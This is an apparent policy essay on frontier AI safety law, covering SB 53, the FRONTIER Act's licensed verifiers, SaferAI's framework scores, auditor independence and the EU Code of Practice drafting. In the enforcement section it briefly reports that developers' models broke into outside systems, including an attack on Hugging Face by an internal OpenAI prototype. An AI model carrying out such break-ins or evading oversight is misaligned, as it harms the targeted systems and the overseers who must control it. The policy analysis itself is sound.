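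The laws' penalty sections also leave out some violations. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic reports, disclose incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty sections apply only to large developers. A small company that trained a very capable model could therefore break these duties without facing those fines. The penalty sections also do not list failure to keep unredacted documents for five years, although an investigator might need those documents to prove another violation.

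A legislature could make it harder to drop a promise just before breaking it:

> A change that weakens a commitment takes effect 60 days after the developer publishes it. The earlier commitment continues to apply to any model whose training began before publication.

A developer might need to abandon a bad safeguard sooner, so the clause would need an exception for changes the regulator approves. Someone would also have to decide which changes weaken a commitment. That is easy when a developer replaces "will" with "may" but hard when it replaces one kind of test with another.

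### Scoring the promises

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, measured how much 12 developers had promised in their frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments, so the scores reflect much of the vagueness that would make a framework hard to inspect.

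The four groups of criteria had equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds and describes dangers, and risk analysis covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
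| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

The lowest overall score was Cohere's 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Developers could improve most in governance, by adopting arrangements that others already have, such as a risk committee. In risk analysis, copying the best practice would score only 28%, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet. A legislature could therefore demand better governance commitments now with more confidence than precise limits on risk.

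The 12 companies' weakest commitments included some that an inspector would need most. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that would show when a model had exceeded the limit. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

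Some promises became weaker during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version replaced this with acceleration compared with "historical rates". In principle, an inspector could have tested the earlier wording with data. xAI made its change a month before California's governor signed SB 53, so the enacted law can't have caused it, but the change shows how easily a company can make a commitment optional.

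Stelling and colleagues based their scores only on the frameworks, not on model cards or internal records, so a careless company that promised a lot would outscore a careful one that wrote little. They also checked whether a process existed on paper without judging its quality, so a company could earn credit for setting a threshold that was far too high. Even a score of 100% would therefore not show that a company's processes were adequate.

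Scoring also took judgment, so an independent team might score the criteria differently. One researcher scored most of them and others reviewed the results. Small gaps between scores mean little, since the study gives G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 38% for governance in its results and 42% in its discussion. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

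The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, averaging about 33% to Anthropic's 29%. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 framework, not the February 2026 version. The scores are best used to identify missing commitments, since they don't show which company is safest.

### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has barely begun. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed break-ins by their models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million,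 whichever is higher.

According to the same article, some lawyers argue that the EU's law does not cover such tests. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as Kodama and Chen quote it. The main driver of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Read literally, the exclusion seems to cover that prototype.

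The strongest reply is that much of the EU's system would make little sense if duties began only at release. The Code recommends giving evaluators access to a model before release and says companies should guard against models that copy themselves. The Commission's guidelines mention requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". But neither the Code nor the guidelines can extend the Act, and a court could decide that both apply only to models on their way to the market. The exclusion would also be less useful to a company testing a model it had already released.

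SB 53 has no such exclusion. It covers a developer once it starts training a large enough model, and it requires a large developer's framework to address the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The transparency report is due only at release. California can therefore regulate a model that is still being tested more easily than the EU can, but mainly by enforcing the developer's own commitments.

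In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap. On November 16, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegations that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public. He alleges that this amounted to a public nuisance and to "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, which are older and broader legal grounds than SB 53. By early December, there was no confirmed penalty under SB 53.

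The allegations suggest why a prosecutor would want to use the older laws. SB 53 does not require a secure test environment, so to win under it, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, made a misleading statement, failed to publish a required document or missed a deadline for reporting an incident. Under nuisance law, he can argue that the testing itself was dangerous. But nuisance law set no precise standard for OpenAI to follow beforehand, and a court may take years to decide what the company should have done.

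### Laws meant to produce evidence

Supporters of SB 53 can fairly answer that the Legislature did not set out to write a complete safety code. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the act as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, adds that governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence and leaves later legislators better informed.

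This is a good argument against writing detailed design standards in 2025. It also explains why the law requires many kinds of disclosure but few safeguards. New York and Illinois have built on California's text, and Illinois added the audits that California had dropped, so legislators may be learning from one another.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that wants a standing federal team of examiners, criticizes these laws for lacking verification. The objection matters even to someone who accepts Carnegie's aim, because unchecked evidence can mislead the next legislature. Reported incidents may rise only because companies are reporting more honestly, which may also explain a rise in the pollution that American chemical plants reported.

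Singer, Bateman and colleagues say that government bodies can verify the companies' claims under this approach. SB 53 provides only limited means to do so. Officials review incident reports and confidential summaries, employees can come forward, and the Attorney General can sue. The Carnegie report concedes part of the criticism by calling on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

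From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists none, that could mean nothing serious happened, the serious events fell outside the definition, or a company failed to report one. The AI Office in Brussels receives reports from many of the same companies under a broader definition, so comparing the two counts would be an easy way to start finding out which explanation is right.

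## Who decides whether a developer's safeguards are good enough?

Incident counts can show that a developer's safeguards were too weak, but only after some years. A law meant to prevent incidents needs someone to judge the safeguards earlier. In the three states with frontier safety laws, the developer makes that judgment itself. Bills in Congress and plans in California would give that role to a licensed private verifier or to the government.

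| Who judges adequacy | What an outsider can check | Who goes largely unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whether it kept its own promises | The developer, when it decides how much to promise |
| A licensed private verifier | Whether the verifier used its approved methods and got the access it needed | The verifier's judgment, and the officials who approved its methods |
| The government | Whether officials applied their published criteria | Officials, if the criteria are secret or the courts defer to them |

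The developer knows its model best and can decide within hours, but outsiders can do little if they disagree. When Anthropic's estimate of how much a model had sped up its research fell just below the threshold, the company itself chose to use the central figure rather than the upper end of the range. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will tend to resolve such doubts in favor of releasing it, even if everyone involved is honest.

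An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes a similar system, in which governments set the outcomes they want and companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which compete to find better methods. But if developers choose their own verifiers, competition can also reward the least demanding ones.

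### How the FRONTIER Act would use verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, in the version that reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses private firms for both compliance and adequacy checks. A large developer is one that in the past three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year, such a developer must hire an auditor to check whether it followed its safety framework. The auditor needs no license, but neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these auditors would have an express right of access to staff and systems as well as documents.

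A developer counts as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an IVO to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report at the same time to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position. This makes it harder for a developer to soften the findings before the government sees them.

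To get a license, an IVO has to submit a plan that names the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use and explains how it will keep them up to date, prescribe corrections, and check that the developer made them. The bill defines acceptable risk loosely, so the IVO's plan has to supply most of the practical detail. Suppose one IVO tests the security of model weights with a ten-day staged attack, and another uses a list of 100 controls. If the Under Secretary approves both plans, the same developer could fail with the first IVO and pass with the second, and it can choose which to hire. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, so the office could prevent this by making some tests compulsory for every IVO.

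The Under Secretary may grant a license only after finding that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Read literally, this standard is impossible to meet, because a verifier's methods cannot ensure acceptable mitigation if the developer is free to ignore the results.

An IVO must lose its license if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a reason to be candid, but also to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness. An IVO that makes 200 recommendations may keep its license without showing the government which few matter.

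### After a bad report

Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer's protection of its model weights is inadequate and recommends a remedy. The developer decides to do nothing and is completely open about it.

| Day | What the bill requires | What this developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary | Receives the report |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | Writes that it will keep its present security |
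| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Receives an opinion that it is not |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report | Sends and publishes both |

The developer has met every deadline and violated none of the duties that carry a fine. Under the bill, hiring a verifier and openly rejecting its advice would bring no penalty. The fine of up to $1 million a day would apply if the developer had misrepresented something important in its response. It would also apply if the developer had refused to hire a verifier, which could cost $365 million over a year.

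Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

The developer in the example would still face some pressure. Customers and journalists could read the published summary. The bill shields IVOs, but not developers, from lawsuits, so if someone later stole the weights and caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could use the IVO's warning against the developer. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to see whether the developer had corrected the fault, but this would only produce another report.

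Minimum requirements for safety frameworks might close part of the gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, a developer's framework must conform to the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary issues. However, the section requiring developers to write a framework doesn't mention those requirements, and its fines apply to violations of "this section". A court might read the two provisions together, but a developer's lawyers would argue against that reading. Adding "and meets the requirements issued under section 3" would resolve the ambiguity.

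### Emergency orders

If an IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

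The developer can apply for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, so a model could pose a "present" risk even if the disaster were years away. The Secretary could rely on this reading to act early, or on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" to justify waiting. The bill would be clearer if it specified how likely the disaster must be, and within what period.

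Even on the wide reading, suspending a model is a drastic remedy for a fault that two weeks of work might fix. A milder one would make the IVO's recommendations binding unless the government disagreed:

> A very large frontier developer shall carry out each corrective action in an assessment report by the date the report sets. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer may ask the Under Secretary to cancel or replace an action. The Under Secretary shall decide within 30 days and publish the reasons. A developer that misses a date violates this section.

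The right to ask for a decision protects the developer from an unreasonable verifier. It probably also protects the law in court, because American courts are wary of letting private parties bind others. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down an act that let some coal producers and miners fix wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Publishing the reasons for each decision would gradually build a record of what counts as good enough.

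Trahan released an outline of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Politico's account of the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, whereas the July text blocks states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

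None of these reported changes would make it a violation to ignore an IVO. More audits would produce more findings, but the developer in the example could answer them all the same way. The change to state law might matter more, because a state could then add a penalty that Congress left out. Someone would still have to decide which of two differently worded laws was stricter.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

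The best evidence on paid private checkers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Factories there had to commission environmental audits from private firms, which they chose and paid themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 of these factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, in which the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers remeasured some emissions to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

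Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus mattered most. Auditors are also easier to check in this way when an engineer can take a reading at the chimney. A second team can repeat some AI tests, such as an attempt to copy model weights, but no instrument can measure the true level of a catastrophic risk. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, so an honest report had consequences. An equally honest report from an IVO would have less effect under the FRONTIER Act.

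American accounting is an example of a system in which companies pay their auditors but a public body inspects the auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created after the Enron scandal, re-examines a selection of audits of listed companies every year. It found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest firms was 20% in 2024.

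An auditor can skip a necessary check on figures that are accurate, so these rates don't mean that 40% of company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB also picks many of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these auditors work to detailed standards that took decades to develop, under an inspector that can fine them. IVOs would start without such standards or experience.

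In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Jim Germer (2026), writing from the accounting profession's side, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

The bill leaves most of the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would write several safeguards into law. Under ARI's plan, developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator administers, as in Gujarat. Verifiers would rotate, and rules would limit staff moves between verifiers and the companies they examine. The plan would also cap the share of revenue a verifier can earn from any one developer.

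The revenue cap would be the weakest of these, because there are so few developers. If five developers pay equal fees, a verifier with no other business gets 20% of its income from each if it works for all five, and 50% from each if it works for two. A cap below 20% would exclude every verifier without other business, and other business often means consulting for the same industry. A fund is more promising, provided that the regulator also chooses the verifier. If a developer can still move its $10 million a year to another verifier, paying through a fund makes little difference.

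Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If the catastrophe destroyed $50 billion of property without hurting anyone, the IVO would owe nothing, however careless it had been.

IVOs probably need some protection from liability. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer and faces a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a $20 billion claim. Its expected liability is $10 million a year, its entire fee, and no insurer would charge less to cover it. ARI accepts limited protection while the government examines the same risks itself, but wants that protection to shrink as the public comes to depend on the private examinations. A cap on liability could also work. If a careless IVO owed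 at most ten times its annual fee, it could lose $100 million but might still find an insurer.

### The government as judge

Under ARI's plan, only the government could decide whether a developer's framework was good enough and impose penalties. Private verifiers could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks. The government would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. If the adequacy of a safeguard were in dispute, the developer would have to halt further development or release until the dispute was resolved.

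This closes the gap in the FRONTIER Act's enforcement, but the halt also gives the government great power over a developer in an ordinary disagreement. An official could stop a safe release just by being slow. ARI would limit the government more in emergencies, when an order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. A similar deadline for ordinary disputes would make the halt easier to defend.

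The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to examine each covered model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. The NSA would look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a company's governance would matter less than under an IVO.

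Other bills would let officials make the earlier decision about which models to examine. One, published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. That definition would include a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold misses. But almost any capable model could be modified in some way, so a developer couldn't be sure whether the law applied until officials had decided.

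A bipartisan outline for a SAFE AI Act combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that companies currently write their own rules, while her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, promises "an outside set of eyes to check their work". An outsider who only checks the work against the company's own rules would not resolve Jacobs's objection.

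Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have left the government much less to decide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Requiring a court's approval protects a company from arbitrary officials, but without licensing, nobody would have checked the evaluators' methods in advance, and a judge would have had to assess them during an emergency.

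California has two new laws on private assessors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence. The state has therefore separated judging whether safeguards are adequate from checking whether developers comply with the law. According to Random Length News, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies in September to speed up work on both laws, and on November 18 he published recommendations from a group of advisers that included Hadfield.

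Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit recursive self-improvement. The state would therefore decide what counts as good enough, and private bodies would test whether developers meet that standard. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor will have to decide whether to pursue the recommendations.

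### Criteria that the developer cannot read

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance. The order also addresses cyber defense, including a voluntary clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)).

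Compliance may be less voluntary in practice. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers must meet requirements that haven't been published. They can't design a model to meet them, and an inspector can't check whether officials treated two companies alike.

Officials have good reason to classify benchmarks for hacking or weapons, because a detailed list of tasks could help an attacker, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But only the questions need to be secret. In the biology test described earlier, the developer never sees the 500 requests, but it knows that its model may answer no more than two. If the pass mark and the abilities tested are classified too, the developer cannot tell in advance whether a model qualifies for review. Verifiers without a security clearance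 and most judges' staff also cannot confirm the result.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. In a hearing on an emergency order, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and bears the burden of justifying it. The bill would also be the only legal basis for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued in any other way would be unenforceable. But the bill has an odd incentive. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods that the department has published. Nothing obliges the department to publish any, so a Secretary who publishes none has a freer hand. A short clause could correct this:

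> The Secretary shall publish the abilities each test measures, the score that triggers a review, and three sample questions. The remaining questions may stay secret. At least two of the developer's employees who hold security clearances shall see any classified evidence against its model.

The sample questions would let a developer estimate its score before the official test. The developer would need employees with security clearances to challenge a mistake. Finding them may be hard for a company with many foreign researchers, but two would be enough.

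### Capacity and speed

Supporters of private verification argue that a government could not hire enough experts or work fast enough, but Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Both are right for now, because qualified inspectors are scarce everywhere.

A government would need roughly 27 to 110 full-time examiners, depending on how long each review takes. With 40 releases a year and ARI's five kinds of risk, there would be 200 reviews to do. If each takes 30 working days of one person's time, that makes 6,000 days, or about 27 examiners. If each takes 120 days, it makes about 110. At $500,000 a person, including high salaries and overheads, the larger team would cost $55 million a year. A national government could afford that, but 110 people with the right skills may not be willing to leave better-paid jobs at the developers.

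A government office needs funding before it can hire staff. In June, a discussion draft from Trahan and Obernolte would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The July bill includes no such sum, and its only fees would pay for a register of large developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions creates the office that would write the rules and license the IVOs. Delegating work to private firms reduces the number of examiners a government needs, but officials still have to understand a verifier's plan well enough to reject a bad one.

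The July bill also dropped the June draft's entire title protecting whistleblowers, who are an easy source of information. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes this omission, and adds that the public can still send confidential incident reports to the Under Secretary. But an employee who used that channel could be fired for it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes the same objection. Among the bill's supporters, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

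Speed is the harder problem for a government that reviews every model. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill allows a developer to go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This keeps a slow agency from blocking a product indefinitely, but it makes the strictness of the law depend on staffing. Suppose the NSA has three teams that each examine one model at a time. With 30-day reviews, they finish about 36 a year, so four of the 40 models are released unexamined. If every review needs the 30-day extension, they finish 18, leaving 22 unexamined. If the law instead barred release without approval, the same shortage would cause long delays for safe models.

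Separating the job of setting standards from the job of measuring models would relieve both shortages. A small government staff could set the pass marks and revise them as the evidence changed. Private verifiers, chosen by the regulator, could then measure each model against those marks without deciding how much risk the public should bear. The government would hear appeals and repeat some of the measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

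A pass mark set in January might be far too lenient by June. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO has seven days to report if it learns of a new ability or a change in a model that means its earlier favorable finding no longer holds. Under a divided system, the verifier could likewise be required to tell the officials who set the pass mark within seven days when a model passes a test that no longer seems adequate.

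## How should criteria be consulted on before they bind?

Before a pass mark becomes binding, officials should show it to the people who would have to meet it and the people who would have to check it. The illustrative clause on model weights shows why. It limits a developer's storage systems so that, even combined, they would need at least 30 days to send out one full copy of the weights. This would slow a thief down, but it would also delay every release by a month, because a developer has to copy the weights from storage to its servers before it can offer a new model to users. An engineer who regularly moves weights would probably notice this problem within minutes, but a lawyer at the regulator might not notice it until the clause was in force.

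A regulator can learn from consultation whether anyone can measure what a draft requires, what compliance would cost, and how a company could satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. Companies have good reason to volunteer the first two but much less reason to point out loopholes, so the regulator usually has to learn about those from security researchers, former employees and competitors. Consultation also makes a rule more legitimate, because a company has a weaker excuse for ignoring it if its objections were considered in public and it can read why they were rejected.

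### From open questions to trial inspections

An American agency can consult the public before it drafts a rule by publishing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. In the notice, the agency describes a problem and asks questions, such as how long it takes to copy a model to a new data center. This is the easiest time to learn that an idea won't work, because nobody has defended it yet. Legislators can also consult early. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline in November to invite feedback while they were still writing the bill.

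Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out notice and comment, the standard procedure for binding federal rules. The agency publishes its legal authority and either the proposed text or a description of the issues. Anyone may then send in data, views or arguments. The section sets no minimum comment period, but agencies often allow 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A company harmed by the rule can sue, and an objection the agency never answered is one of the best grounds for doing so.

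Courts also require the final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal. If an agency proposed a limit for storage systems and the comments showed that thieves were more likely to attack the servers, the agency would probably have to start again with a new proposal. The requirement protects people who had no reason to comment on the first version, but it discourages agencies from making the large changes that the best comments call for. Agencies therefore do much of their consultation before they publish a proposal.

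In negotiated rulemaking, the agency convenes a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, in which representatives of the main interests try to agree on a draft. The draft then goes through notice and comment. Supporters hoped this would save time and prevent lawsuits, expecting that people would seldom sue over a text they had helped write. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found little sign of either benefit at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for its significant rules in general. Six of the 12 negotiated rules faced a legal challenge, compared with about a quarter of the significant rules.

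Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had included negotiations that were never completed, and that the completed ones took about a third less time. Twelve rules are too few to settle whether the procedure saves time. For frontier AI, requiring unanimity would also give each developer on the committee a veto.

Technical standards committees go into more engineering detail. In Europe, experts from national standards bodies write a draft by consensus, publish it for comment and put it to a vote. For the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply.

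None of these procedures shows whether an inspector can use the resulting text. In a trial inspection, inspectors apply the draft criteria to real companies without penalties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran such a trial in 1999, testing a new system of inspections and performance indicators at nine plant sites for six months before extending it to the whole industry in 2000. A trial takes longer than reading comments, but it can reveal problems that no commenter foresaw.

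### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, at first leaned toward drafting the Code in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the technical safeguards group. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2023 blueprint for frontier regulation, was a vice-chair of the governance group.

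The work opened on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants, and the companies that the Code would cover had their own workshop on October 23, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records. The chairs then published three drafts:

| Stage | Date | Time to comment | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed in September 2024 | Several weeks | 427 |
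| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | 19 days | Not in the draft's count |
| Final Code | July 10, 2025 | None | None |

The submission counts come from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The 13 chairs had three weeks between the first deadline and the second draft, so together they had to work through about 17 submissions a day. They admitted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that new wording might not survive, and that they might not have got to the wording they left unchanged. The Code came ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of May 2, 2025, and about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

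Some of the methods used to consult on the EU's Code of Practice are worth copying. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs printed open questions beside the measures they were unsure about, including "How should adequacy be defined in this context?" Boxes in the second draft explained what had changed and why. The box on outside assessment summarized the disagreement between commenters who wanted stricter requirements and developers who feared that these would amount to a system of prior approval. The comment form was less useful for judging whether a measure would work, since it collected evidence mainly of popularity. It asked participants to rate their opinion of each part of the Code, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024).

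### Who could talk to the drafters

Every participant could send written comments, but the companies building the models had more direct access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes special workshops where these companies met the chairs. Fifteen of the invited organizations, nearly half, were American companies. About 350 other organizations could not attend, and the investigation's sources said they had not received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

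In the larger meetings, these organizations submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organizers said only minor changes were still possible.

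Companies also complained about the process. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true of the number of participants. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. But *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported in late June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

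Corporate Europe Observatory also raised concerns about the consultants who helped run the process. It found that Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office. Its sources said the consultants reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters, which is a sensitive job because a summary can leave things out. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

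### What happened to the wording

The investigators concluded that the companies had used their access to weaken the Code (Euronews, 2025). Their best example is large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that developers should not have to treat it as a systemic risk, and the third draft made doing so optional in most cases. A group of members of the European Parliament objected that the drafts were narrowing a law legislators had already agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The timing fits the investigators' explanation but can't prove that lobbying caused the change.

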